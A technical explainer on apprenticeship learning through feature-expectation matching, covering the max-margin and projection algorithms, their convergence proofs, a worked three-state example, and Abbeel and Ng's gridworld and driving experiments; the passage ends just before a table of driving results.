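# Apprenticeship learning: matching an expert's feature expectations, and what this reveals about the expert's reward

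## The problem: an expert to watch and no reward to maximise

Apprenticeship learning is a family of methods for learning to make a sequence of decisions from recordings of an expert, without being given a measure of success. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to collect as much numerical reward as possible over time. Reinforcement learning ordinarily starts from a reward function, but apprenticeship learning starts from the expert's demonstrations and a list of things the reward might depend on. It produces a rule for acting that does about as well as the expert. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave the problem the form that most later work uses.

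In Abbeel and Ng's example of highway driving, a driver balances keeping a safe following distance, staying away from the kerb and pedestrians, maintaining a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. To write a reward function, someone has to assign a number to each of these. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they wrote that they did not believe they could choose those numbers with confidence. An algorithm also needs the reward as a function of where the cars are, so a description in English, such as their suggestion of "personal happiness", is not enough. In practice, engineers adjusted the numbers by hand until the system behaved as they wanted.

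That habit has lasted. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that trial-and-error reward design is pervasive in research on self-driving cars, and its eight simple sanity checks found flaws in many published reward functions. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the objectives of driving conflict and that driving depends on context such as region and weather. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) still calls reward design very challenging, and warns that an optimiser can exploit a badly written reward in undesirable ways.

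Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) observe in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* that people who cannot state a reward exactly can usually say what it must depend on, and that demonstrations of good behaviour are often plentiful. Both observations hold for driving, and they make demonstrations an attractive substitute for an exact reward.

Abbeel and Ng tried the idea in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, from a "nice" one that avoided collisions and preferred the right lane to a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm received no reward, only a summary of how much time the driver spent in each lane, off the road, and at each distance from the nearest car. The nice driver spent about 60% of the time in the right lane, and so did the learned policy. The match was less exact for the nasty style. The demonstrator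 spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learned policy 32%, although their collision figures were close (0.117 and 0.133). Abbeel and Ng judged every style recognisable, but they had no true reward to score the results with, and they picked each final policy by inspection. The experiment therefore shows that a few summary numbers can be enough to reproduce a recognisable driving style, while the case for the algorithm's performance rests on the mathematics.

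### States, features and policies

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model of sequential choice. At each step the learner occupies a state $s$ from a finite set $S$ and chooses an action $a$ from a finite set $A$. The next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which depends only on the current state and action. A distribution $D$ gives the starting state, and a reward function $R$ assigns a number to each state. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and below 1. A reward of 1 at every step forever therefore adds up to $H = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. This $H$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that count. It is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$ and 2 when $\gamma = 1/2$.

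Apprenticeship learning deletes $R$ and keeps the rest, an object that the literature writes MDP\R. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it earns on average:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\right].$$

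Nobody can compute this without $R$, so the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. The features $\phi(s)$ of a state $s$ are a list of $k$ numbers, each between 0 and 1. In driving, one feature might be 1 when the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise. The learner knows the features but not the weights $w$. Abbeel and Ng also require the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1, written $\|w\|_1 \le 1$, which keeps every reward between $-1$ and 1.

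Substitute this into the definition of value. The weights do not depend on time or chance, so they come out of the sum and out of the expectation:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\big[w \cdot \phi(s_t) \mid \pi\big] = w \cdot \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s_t) \mid \pi\big] = w \cdot \mu(\pi).$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the feature expectations of the policy. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, call this name somewhat misleading, because each coordinate is an expected discounted sum over time and can be as large as $H$. The policy affects its value only through $\mu(\pi)$, which the learner can compute from the dynamics or estimate by running the policy, so the only unknown is $w$.

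Assuming that the reward is linear in the features is less restrictive than it seems, because any reward can be written as a weighted sum if every state–action pair has its own feature. But $k$ is then enormous, and the features encode no knowledge about the task. At the other extreme, as Syed and colleagues point out, a single feature whose weight has a known sign leaves nothing to infer, and the problem is an ordinary MDP. The useful cases lie between these extremes, where someone has identified a modest number of relevant quantities and chosen them well.

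We write $\mu_E$ for the expert's feature expectations. The learner computes an estimate $\hat\mu_E$ from $m$ recorded trajectories by adding up the discounted features along each one and averaging the totals. Recordings are finite, and cutting them off after $L$ steps adds an error of at most $\gamma^L H$ to each coordinate. With $\gamma = 0.99$, keeping that error under 0.1 takes 688 steps.

A finer description of behaviour sits underneath the feature expectations. The occupancy measure of a policy is a table with one entry for each state–action pair, holding the expected discounted number of visits:

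$$x^{\pi}_{s,a} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbf{1}\{s_t = s,\ a_t = a\} \,\Big|\, \pi\right].$$

The entries of the occupancy measure sum to $H$. Multiplying each entry by the features of its state and summing the results gives $\mu(\pi)$. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same feature expectations, but policies with very different patterns of visits can also share the same $k$ feature expectations. This means a learner can do as well as the expert while behaving differently.

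Most of these algorithms return a mixed policy. To run one, draw a single policy at random from a list before the first step and follow it to the end, with no further draws along the way. If the draw gives $\pi_1$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise, the feature expectations are the plain average $\lambda\mu(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda)\mu(\pi_2)$. (A mixed policy can also be turned into a single policy of equal value, by way of occupancy measures.)

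The feature expectations of each deterministic policy are a point in $k$-dimensional space. Those of mixed policies fill exactly the region between these points, their convex hull, which *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) calls the feature expectations polytope. The polytope can have up to $|A|^{|S|}$ corners. One of Abbeel and Ng's test problems, a grid of 128 by 128 squares with four actions, has $4^{16384}$ deterministic policies, so there are far too many to list. But by Carathéodory's theorem, any single point of the polytope is a mixture of at most $k+1$ corners. The expert's true $\mu_E$ lies in the polytope, but the estimate $\hat\mu_E$ may fall outside it because it comes from a limited number of demonstrations. If an action succeeds half the time but happened to succeed in three of four demonstrations, there may be no policy whose feature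 expectations match the demonstrated average.

### Why close features mean close values

Suppose the learner has found a policy $\pi$ whose feature expectations are within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. Take any weights of Euclidean length at most 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the product of two vectors by the product of their lengths, so

$$|V(\pi) - V(\pi_E)| = |w \cdot (\mu(\pi) - \mu_E)| \le \|w\|_2 \, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

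This is Abbeel and Ng's central step, and it means the learner does not have to find $w$. If the learner brings its feature expectations close to the expert's, which are known, the guarantee holds for every allowed reward, including the true one. The argument does not require the expert to be optimal, but it requires the learner and expert to face the same dynamics and the same distribution of starting states.

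There is a second version. Let $d = \mu(\pi) - \mu_E$, and suppose that the largest coordinate of $d$, ignoring signs, is at most $\varepsilon$. For weights with $\|w\|_1 \le 1$, Hölder's inequality gives

$$|w \cdot d| \le \sum_{i=1}^{k} |w_i|\,|d_i| \le \|w\|_1 \, \|d\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\|d\|_\infty$ stands for that largest coordinate. In words, a weighted sum of errors, with weights that total at most 1, cannot exceed the worst single error.

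Each bound is tight for its own set of weights. Under the Euclidean constraint, the worst $w$ points along $d$ and the loss is exactly $\|d\|_2$. Under the other constraint, the worst $w$ puts all its weight on the coordinate of $d$ with the largest magnitude, and the loss is exactly $\|d\|_\infty$. With $k$ features, the Euclidean distance is between 1 and $\sqrt{k}$ times the largest-coordinate distance. For example, if 100 features are each off by 0.01, the Euclidean distance is 0.1 and the largest-coordinate distance is 0.01.

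Abbeel and Ng assume $\|w\|_1 \le 1$ but measure distance with the Euclidean norm. This is valid, because a vector's Euclidean length never exceeds the sum of its absolute values, but it is stricter than their assumption requires. Syed and Schapire measure distance by the largest coordinate difference. Gammelli and colleagues state the reduction for weights of Euclidean length at most 1, a larger set, under which a single reward can reach $\sqrt{k}$. Part of the apparent difference between the algorithms comes from this choice of norm. To guarantee a Euclidean error of $\varepsilon$ from separate estimates of $k$ coordinates, each estimate must be accurate to within $\varepsilon/\sqrt{k}$. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so this stricter target requires $k$ times as many.

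The guarantee bounds the absolute error $\varepsilon$, but the maximum possible value $H$ depends on $\gamma$, so an error of 1 is negligible at $\gamma = 0.99$ and serious at $\gamma = 1/2$. The guarantee is also two-sided. Syed and Schapire observe that a learner that matches features will do almost as well as the expert "but also almost as badly".

### Demonstrations, planning and interaction

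Bounds in this literature count three different things, and a claim that one method is "more efficient" may concern any of them.

Expert sample complexity is the number of demonstrations needed to reach error $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. It determines how well $\hat\mu_E$ approximates $\mu_E$. The learner collects the demonstrations once, and producing them usually takes human time.

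Iteration complexity is the number of rounds an algorithm runs. In a typical round, the algorithm guesses some weights, finds a best policy for the resulting reward (the planning step), and then computes that policy's feature expectations. Syed and Schapire identify the last two operations as the demanding ones. If the learner knows the transition probabilities, these operations require only computation and no further demonstrations from the expert.

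Interaction complexity is the number of episodes that the learner must run itself, in an environment whose dynamics it does not know. An algorithm that takes few iterations can still need many episodes. In a driving experiment, Zahavy and colleagues ran their algorithms for 50 iterations and estimated the feature expectations of each policy from 1,000 simulated trajectories. Evaluation alone therefore took about 50,000 trajectories, not counting those used for planning. They warn against confusing these simulated trajectories with samples from the expert.

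Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, remark that earlier work mostly bounded the number of optimisation iterations and typically assumed a known environment. They instead count interactions with the environment. Their algorithm replaces the full planning step with one small policy improvement per round, so its rounds are not comparable with those of other algorithms. Newer papers, such as *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025), report demonstrations and interactions separately. The lower bounds in that paper suggest that demonstrations help to estimate the reward, while interactions help to learn the transitions.

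Syed and Schapire sketch a way to estimate unknown dynamics from the expert's trajectories, without interacting with the environment. But the number of demonstrations needed then grows with the size of the state space, whereas it otherwise depends only on the number of features.

### Neither copying actions nor recovering the reward

The obvious alternative is behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the recordings by supervised learning, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. This needs no features, reward or planning. Its classic weakness is that, as Shani and colleagues put it, the cloned policy is undetermined in states the expert never visited, whereas a learner that must match the expert's totals has to return to states the expert did visit. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a city. A clone learns to turn right at one junction but has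 no guidance at a junction the expert never passed. A learner that has picked up the expert's preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route from anywhere.

Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment supports the same conclusion. A mimic that repeated the expert's action in familiar squares, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations than feature matching did. The comparison somewhat favoured the feature matcher, which could plan with an exact model of the grid that the mimic lacked.

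That difference in knowledge may better explain the advantage. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that the apparent gap between cloning and methods that keep querying the expert disappears when the learner can represent the expert's policy accurately. This weakens the old argument that a clone's errors must compound. Viano and colleagues instead distinguish the methods by what each has to learn. Cloning fits the expert's full distribution over actions, including arbitrary choices between equally good options, while apprenticeship learning, which they class as value-based, aims to recover only enough to match the expert's return. If a driver always passes on the left out of habit, and no feature records the side, a clone has to learn the habit but a feature matcher can ignore it.

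Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, is the other neighbour. The title of Abbeel and Ng's paper mentions it, and each round of their algorithm does guess a reward. Yet they say plainly that the method may never recover the expert's true one. Zahavy and colleagues write the two problems side by side. Leaving out a constant, which is zero when the learner knows $\mu_E$ exactly and weights may point in any direction, they are:

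- Apprenticeship learning: find a policy $\psi$ such that $w \cdot \mu(\psi) \ge w \cdot \mu_E - \varepsilon$ for every allowed $w$.
- IRL: find allowed weights $w$ such that $w \cdot \mu_E \ge w \cdot \mu(\psi) - \varepsilon$ for every policy $\psi$.

The first problem is to find one policy that is safe against all rewards. The second is to find one reward under which no policy beats the expert by more than $\varepsilon$. This second problem has many solutions, including the useless $w = 0$.

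### A triangle to work in

We can follow the algorithms by hand on a very small problem. The learner starts in a state whose two features are both zero, then chooses one of three states, A, B or C, and stays in it forever. Their features are $\phi(A) = (1,0)$, $\phi(B) = (0,1)$ and $\phi(C) = (0,0)$, and the discount factor is $1/2$. The learner reaches its chosen state at step 1, so the discounted weights on that state's features sum to $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = 1$. The feature expectations of "go to A" are therefore $(1,0)$, those of "go to B" are $(0,1)$, and those of "go to C" are $(0,0)$.

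With the first feature on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical, C is at the origin, A is one unit to the right, and B is one unit up. The polytope is the right-angled triangle with these corners, and the points on its slanted side, from A to B, have coordinates that sum to 1. If three actions are available in each of the four states, there are $3^4 = 81$ deterministic policies, but actions taken after arrival change nothing, so all 81 map to only three points.

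Expert 1 enters A in 70% of runs and B in 30%, so $\mu_E = (0.7, 0.3)$, which lies on the slanted side, three tenths of the way from A to B. Expert 2 enters A in 50% of runs, B in 30% and C in 20%, so $\mu_E = (0.5, 0.3)$, which is inside the triangle, about 0.14 from the slanted side, its nearest edge. Because the expert makes only one real decision, cloning the expert's action frequencies would also match these vectors. The example is therefore useful for comparing apprenticeship algorithms with each other, but not with cloning.

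Suppose a learner watches Expert 1 and always goes to A. The gap is $d = (0.3, -0.3)$, with largest coordinate 0.3 and Euclidean length about 0.42. If the true weights are $(1,0)$, the learner earns 1 and the expert earns 0.7. If they are $(0,1)$, the learner earns 0 and the expert earns 0.3, which is the largest shortfall possible for weights with $\|w\|_1 \le 1$. For weights of Euclidean length 1, the largest shortfall is about 0.42, at roughly $(-0.71, 0.71)$. A learner that goes to A in 65% of runs and to B in the rest reduces these largest shortfalls to 0.05 and about 0.07.

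The guarantee also means that a learner that matches Expert 2's feature expectations does no better than Expert 2. If the learner matches $(0.5, 0.3)$ by copying Expert 2's mixture, it also goes to C in one run out of five, and those runs earn nothing if both features are worth having.

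## The max-margin and projection methods

The feature expectations polytope has far too many corners to list, so a learner has to find the useful ones a few at a time. Abbeel and Ng do this with a loop, which Gammelli and colleagues still teach. In each iteration, the learner chooses weights under which the expert beats the policies collected so far, finds an optimal policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. The planning step could return the expert's own policy, so the new policy does at least as well as the expert under those weights, and the gap between the expert and the collection shrinks. The max-margin and projection versions of the loop differ in how they choose the weights.

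### Max-margin

1. Pick any policy $\pi_0$, compute its feature expectations $\mu_0$ and store both.
2. Among all weights $w$ of Euclidean length at most 1, find those that make the expert's smallest lead over the stored policies as large as possible. Call that lead $t$, the margin.
3. If $t \le \varepsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, find a best policy for the reward $w \cdot \phi(s)$, compute its feature expectations, store them and go back to step 2.

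In symbols, step 2 computes

$$t = \max_{\|w\|_2 \le 1} \; \min_{j} \; w \cdot (\mu_E - \mu_j),$$

where $j$ runs over the stored policies. This is a quadratic program, because the limit on the length of $w$ is quadratic. (A limit on the sum of the absolute weights would have made it a linear program.) It is also the problem that a support vector machine solves. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two groups of points with the widest possible gap. Here one group contains only $\mu_E$ and the other contains the feature expectations of every stored policy, and $w$ is the direction perpendicular to the separating boundary. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the loop in these terms. Each round trains a classifier to tell the expert from every policy so far, and then searches for a policy that the classifier labels as the expert.

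The margin also has a geometric meaning. Let $M$ be the convex hull of the stored feature expectations, that is, everything the learner can reach by mixing stored policies. For fixed $w$, no mixture scores higher than its best member, so the expert's smallest lead over the stored policies is also its smallest lead over their mixtures. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then allows us to swap the maximum and the minimum:

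$$t = \min_{\mu \in M} \; \max_{\|w\|_2 \le 1} \; w \cdot (\mu_E - \mu) = \min_{\mu \in M} \|\mu_E - \mu\|_2.$$

So $t$ is the distance from the expert to the nearest mixture of stored policies. While $t$ is positive, the best $w$ points from that mixture towards the expert.

On the triangle, with Expert 1 at $(0.7, 0.3)$, the loop starts from "go to C" and takes two planning steps. At first the only stored point is the origin, so $w$ points along $(0.7, 0.3)$ and the margin is 0.76. A is the best destination under these weights, so the hull becomes the bottom edge of the triangle, from C to A. The hull's nearest point to the expert is $(0.7, 0)$, at distance 0.3, so $w$ becomes $(0, 1)$. Planning with these weights gives B, and the hull becomes the whole triangle. The expert lies in it, so the margin is zero.

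Expert 2, at $(0.5, 0.3)$, produces the same sequence of policies, but it is strictly inside the triangle, so for any nonzero weights some corner does better than the expert. Only $w = 0$ therefore achieves the final margin of zero. The loop has matched the expert's behaviour, but its final weights give no information about the expert's reward.

### Choosing which policy to run

When the loop stops, the learner has a list of policies. For every $w$ of length at most 1, at least one policy on the list is guaranteed to earn at most $\varepsilon$ less than the expert. The policy that meets this bound depends on $w$, which the learner does not know.

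Abbeel and Ng offer two options. The designer can examine the policies and pick one that behaves acceptably, or the learner can solve one more quadratic program to find the mixture nearest to $\mu_E$ and run that. By the duality above, this mixture's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's under every allowed reward. By Carathéodory's theorem, the mixture needs at most $k+1$ policies. The designer need examine only these, because at least one of them earns as much as the mixture under the true reward, and therefore falls short of the expert by at most $\varepsilon$.

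The two options can lead to different behaviour. With Expert 1, the list is C, A and B. A designer who can tell that A is the good outcome will pick "go to A", which beats the expert, while the matching mixture of 70% A and 30% B only equals the expert. If B is the good outcome, "go to A" does worse than the expert. Inspection can therefore beat the expert, but only because the designer supplies some of the knowledge about the reward that the method was meant to work without.

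### Projection

The projection method does not need the quadratic program. It keeps one running point $\bar\mu$, starting at $\mu_0$, instead of the whole hull. Each round has three steps.

1. Set $w = \mu_E - \bar\mu$. If this vector is no longer than $\varepsilon$, stop.
2. Find a best policy $\pi$ for the reward $w \cdot \phi(s)$ and compute $\mu(\pi)$.
3. Move $\bar\mu$ to the point nearest to $\mu_E$ on the line through $\bar\mu$ and $\mu(\pi)$:

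$$\bar\mu \leftarrow \bar\mu + \alpha\,(\mu(\pi) - \bar\mu), \qquad \alpha = \frac{(\mu(\pi) - \bar\mu)\cdot(\mu_E - \bar\mu)}{\|\mu(\pi) - \bar\mu\|_2^2}.$$

Apart from planning and evaluating the policy, each round needs only a few sums over $k$ numbers. Zahavy and colleagues add a step that makes a separate search for the final mixture unnecessary. In each round, they multiply the probability of every earlier policy by $1-\alpha$ and give probability $\alpha$ to the new one. The mixed policy always has feature expectations $\bar\mu$, so the learner can run it as soon as the loop stops.

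For Expert 1, again starting from C, the first weights are $(0.7, 0.3)$ and the best policy is A. The point nearest to the expert on the line from C to A is $(0.7, 0)$. So far this is the same as max-margin. The second weights are $(0, 0.3)$, the best policy is B, and

$$\alpha = \frac{(-0.7)(0) + (1)(0.3)}{0.7^2 + 1^2} = \frac{0.3}{1.49} \approx 0.201.$$

The running point moves about a fifth of the way towards B, to $(0.559, 0.201)$. The weights then become $(0.141, 0.099)$, which favour A again.

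| Planning steps | Best policy | $\alpha$ | Running point | Distance to expert | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | (0, 0) | 0.762 | 100% |
| 1 | A | 0.700 | (0.700, 0) | 0.300 | 30% |
| 2 | B | 0.201 | (0.559, 0.201) | 0.172 | 24% |
| 3 | A | 0.180 | (0.638, 0.165) | 0.148 | 20% |

Expert 1 never goes to C, and the planning step never returned it. C is in the mixture only because the algorithm started there, yet it still has about 20% of the probability after three planning steps. Its share shrinks only by the factor $1-\alpha$ at each step, and $\alpha$ gets smaller as the running point approaches the slanted side. A fourth step, towards B, reduces the distance to 0.131 and leaves C with 18%. If both features are worth having, the learner wastes nearly one run in five.

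The fault lies in the running mixture and not in the policies found. After two planning steps the learner has already seen A and B, and the nearest-mixture program from the previous subsection would return 70% A and 30% B exactly. Projection saves itself that program in every round, and in this example it pays with extra planning steps, which usually cost far more. (Zahavy and colleagues repair this with "away steps", which take probability from policies that no longer help.)

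### Why the distance shrinks, and how fast

Both versions rest on one lemma about a single round. Suppose $\mu_E$ lies in the polytope and $\bar\mu$ is a point of the polytope at distance $D > 0$ from it. Let $\pi$ be a best policy for the weights $\mu_E - \bar\mu$, and let $D'$ be the distance from $\mu_E$ to the line through $\bar\mu$ and $\mu(\pi)$. Then

$$\frac{D'}{D} \le \frac{\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{k + (1-\gamma)^2 D^2}}.$$

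For the proof, write $e = \mu_E - \bar\mu$ for the remaining gap and $p = \mu(\pi) - \bar\mu$ for the direction of the move. The policy $\pi$ is best for the weights $e$, and the expert's policy was available too, so $e \cdot \mu(\pi) \ge e \cdot \mu_E$. Subtracting $e \cdot \bar\mu$ from both sides gives

$$e \cdot p \ge e \cdot e = D^2.$$

In other words, the move goes at least as far in the expert's direction as the expert is. By Pythagoras, projecting onto the line along $p$ leaves a squared distance of $D^2 - (e\cdot p)^2/\|p\|_2^2$. Dividing by $D^2$ and using the inequality just found,

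$$\frac{D'^2}{D^2} = 1 - \frac{(e \cdot p)^2}{D^2\,\|p\|_2^2} \le 1 - \frac{D^2}{\|p\|_2^2}.$$

All feature expectations lie in a $k$-dimensional cube with side $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, whose diagonal is $\sqrt{k}\,H$, so $\|p\|_2$ cannot exceed that. With $x = D^2/(kH^2)$, the ratio of squared distances is at most $1 - x$. This is never more than $1/(1+x)$, which is the square of the bound in the lemma. (Abbeel and Ng get there by a slightly longer route.)

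The new point must also be a mixture, so $\alpha$ must lie between 0 and 1. It is positive because $e \cdot p$ is positive. Since $D^2 \le e \cdot p$, and $e \cdot p \le D\,\|p\|_2$ by Cauchy–Schwarz, $D$ is at most $\|p\|_2$. Therefore $e \cdot p \le D\,\|p\|_2 \le \|p\|_2^2$, which gives $\alpha \le 1$.

The lemma also applies to max-margin, where $\bar\mu$ is the point in the whole hull nearest to the expert's feature expectations. The next hull contains the segment from $\bar\mu$ to $\mu(\pi)$, so its nearest point is at least as close to the expert's feature expectations as the projection is.

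The number of rounds follows quickly. As long as the distance is at least $\varepsilon$, each round multiplies its square by at most $1 - \varepsilon^2/(kH^2)$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon^2/(kH^2)}$ (here $e$ is the base of natural logarithms). The squared distance starts at no more than $kH^2$, so after $n$ rounds it is at most $kH^2 e^{-n\varepsilon^2/(kH^2)}$. This falls to $\varepsilon^2$ once

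$$n \ge \frac{kH^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{kH^2}{\varepsilon^2} = O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right).$$

The bound on the number of iterations in Abbeel and Ng's theorem does not depend on the number of states, although each planning step gets harder as the state space grows. Zahavy and colleagues later removed the logarithmic factor from the bound.

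The lemma in the original paper instead has $k/\sqrt{k^2 + (1-\gamma)^2D^2}$ on the right, because its proof bounds the length of a vector in the cube by $k/(1-\gamma)$ rather than $\sqrt{k}/(1-\gamma)$. That inequality is true but weaker. It would replace $k$ with $k^2$ in the theorem, which would multiply the leading factor by 64 when there are 64 features. The theorem is still correct, because the closing lines of its proof use $\sqrt{k}$. Ambainis and Lim (2025), in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*, restate the lemma with $\sqrt{k}$.

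The bound is very loose in practice. For the triangle, with $k = 2$, $H = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.15$, it allows about 2,100 planning steps, but the run above needed three. Most of the looseness comes from the inequality $e \cdot p \ge D^2$. In the second round of that run, $e \cdot p$ was 0.3 and $D^2$ was 0.09, so the distance fell by 43%, while the lemma's guaranteed reduction was less than 1%.

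### Noisy estimates and imperfect planning

The proof used the fact that some policy achieves $\mu_E$. In practice the learner has only the estimate $\hat\mu_E$, which may lie outside the polytope. Suppose a badly calibrated recorder produces the estimate $(1.2, 0.1)$ in the triangle example. From C, the planning step returns A, and the formula gives $\alpha = 1.2$. The new point would be $(1.2, 0)$, which is not a valid mixture because C would have probability $-20\%$.

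Zahavy and colleagues point out that the learner must therefore clip $\alpha$ to $[0, 1]$. The running point then reaches A and stays there, because the next weights are $(0.2, 0.1)$ and the best policy for them is A again. A is the nearest point of the triangle to the estimate, but the distance is still 0.22, so a learner that stops only when the distance is at most $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would loop forever.

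The stopping rule has failed here, since the learner has already found the best available answer. Replacing two points with their nearest points in a convex set never increases the distance between them. The true $\mu_E$ is already in the polytope and so is its own nearest point, which means that the nearest point to $\hat\mu_E$ is no further from $\mu_E$ than $\hat\mu_E$ was. Aiming for the nearest point therefore adds nothing to the estimation error, whose size depends on the number of demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng treat this case in a longer version of their proof, which shows convergence to a small ball around $\hat\mu_E$, with a radius $\rho$ large enough for the ball to touch the polytope.

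Planning is rarely exact either. The conference paper says only that approximate planning "offers no special difficulties". Ambainis and Lim work the case out, with a planner that returns a policy within $\varepsilon_{RL}$ of the best value. They require $\varepsilon \ge \sqrt{\varepsilon_{RL}}$ and give the bound

$$O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2(\varepsilon^2 - \varepsilon_{RL})}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

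The analysis of noisy estimates relies on the longer proof, obtained from Abbeel and Ng. Errors in the other subroutines add to the radius of the ball but don't change the number of rounds.

Their derivation has gaps. One step drops a factor of 2 on $\varepsilon_{RL}$, and the last step uses an upper bound on a logarithm where the argument needs a lower bound. The conclusion still holds in a slightly different form. If the planner can fall short of the best value by up to $\varepsilon_{RL}$, the key inequality weakens to $e \cdot p \ge D^2 - \varepsilon_{RL}$. When $D^2 \ge 2\varepsilon_{RL}$, the right-hand side is at least $D^2/2$, so the guaranteed reduction in squared distance is at least a quarter of what exact planning gives. Four times the original number of rounds is then enough, with $\alpha$ capped at 1 where necessary.

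The planner needs an accuracy of about $\varepsilon^2$ because of how the weights are scaled. The weight vector $\mu_E - \bar\mu$ shrinks as the learner improves, and the expert's lead over the running point under these weights is only $D^2$. If the learner rescales the weights to length 1 before planning, the lead is $D$, and a planning error of up to $\varepsilon/2$ gives the same factor of four.

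A more practical problem is that the stopping test in their algorithm measures the distance from $\hat\mu_E$ to each stored policy separately, although the convergence argument concerns mixtures. On the triangle, the single policy nearest to Expert 1 is A, at distance 0.42. Their threshold is $2\varepsilon$, so for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.21 the test would never succeed, even if a mixture matched the expert exactly. Testing the distance to the running point instead would fix this.

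The main contribution of Ambainis and Lim is an account of what one round costs. They assume a simulator that can draw a next state from any chosen state and action, and features of Euclidean length at most 1. Ignoring logarithms, planning to accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes time of order $|S||A|/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3)$, and estimating the new policy's feature expectations accurately enough takes $k/(\varepsilon^6(1-\gamma)^7)$. Including the search for weights, they bound a round by

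$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{k + |S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^7\,\varepsilon^6\,(\varepsilon^2 - \varepsilon_{RL})}\right).$$

Their quantum version replaces $k + |S||A|$ with $\sqrt{k} + |S|\sqrt{|A|}$, but the powers of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $1/\varepsilon$ rise to 16 and 24 respectively. On a problem with 64 features and four actions, the square roots shrink the two terms by factors of 8 and 2. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the extra powers of $1/(1-\gamma)$ alone multiply the bound by $10^{18}$. A better analysis may lower these upper bounds, but for now the quantum algorithm has the better guarantee only when there are extremely many features or actions and the required accuracy is modest.

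### The gridworld

Abbeel and Ng tested both versions on their grid of 128 by 128 squares, where each action had a 30% chance of failing and producing a random move. They divided the grid into 64 blocks of 16 by 16 squares and gave each block one feature, equal to 1 inside the block and 0 elsewhere. Each block had a 90% chance of getting a reward weight of zero and otherwise got a random positive weight, so a typical grid had about six rewarding blocks. The expert followed an optimal policy for these weights, and the discount factor was 0.99.

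One experiment measured how fast the distance falls when the learner knows $\mu_E$ exactly. Averaged over 40 runs, the two methods converged at similar rates, with projection slightly ahead. This is a little surprising because max-margin makes better use of its stored policies, but the lemma compares the methods only from the same starting point. After a few rounds they plan for different weights and collect different policies, and max-margin isn't guaranteed to collect the better ones. On this evidence, the simpler projection method converges at least as fast. The triangle example may overstate projection's weakness, because it has only three corners and max-margin soon stores all of them.

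Their chart covers 30 rounds, with distances multiplied by $1-\gamma$ so that each feature expectation lies between 0 and 1. The vertical scale ends at 0.04. With 64 features, the bound derived above guarantees even that distance only after more than 400,000 rounds.

The other experiment varied the number of demonstrations from one to 100,000 and averaged the results over 20 grids. It compared feature matching with the mimic described earlier and with two imitators that treated each block as a unit. One chose each action as often as the expert had in that block, and the other always took the expert's most common action there. Feature matching approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, and it needed even fewer when Abbeel and Ng specified which blocks had nonzero weights. The two block-based imitators beat the mimic when demonstrations were scarce, because they generalise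 across a block. But good behaviour in this grid varies within a block, so they never reached the expert's level.

Abbeel and Ng scored feature matching by the best policy on its final list. This favored the method, because picking that policy requires either the true reward or someone very good at judging policies by inspection. The mixture of policies whose feature expectations are nearest the expert's can be found without either, but it could score lower.

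### The driving simulator

In the driving experiment, the learner's car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic, and could steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Because it could not brake, it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. Of the 15 features, five described the car's lateral position and ten described the distance to the nearest car in its lane. Each demonstration was a single trajectory of 1,200 samples, and the algorithm ran for 30 iterations on a discretised version of the problem.

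Besides the nice and nasty styles, either Abbeel or Ng demonstrated three others: keeping to the right lane but leaving the road to avoid cars, driving off the road on the right but returning to hit cars, and staying in the middle lane regardless of traffic. Their paper gives figures for six of the 15 features for each style. Each pair in the table below shows the demonstrator's figure, then the learned policy's. The last column is the Euclidean distance between the two over those six features.

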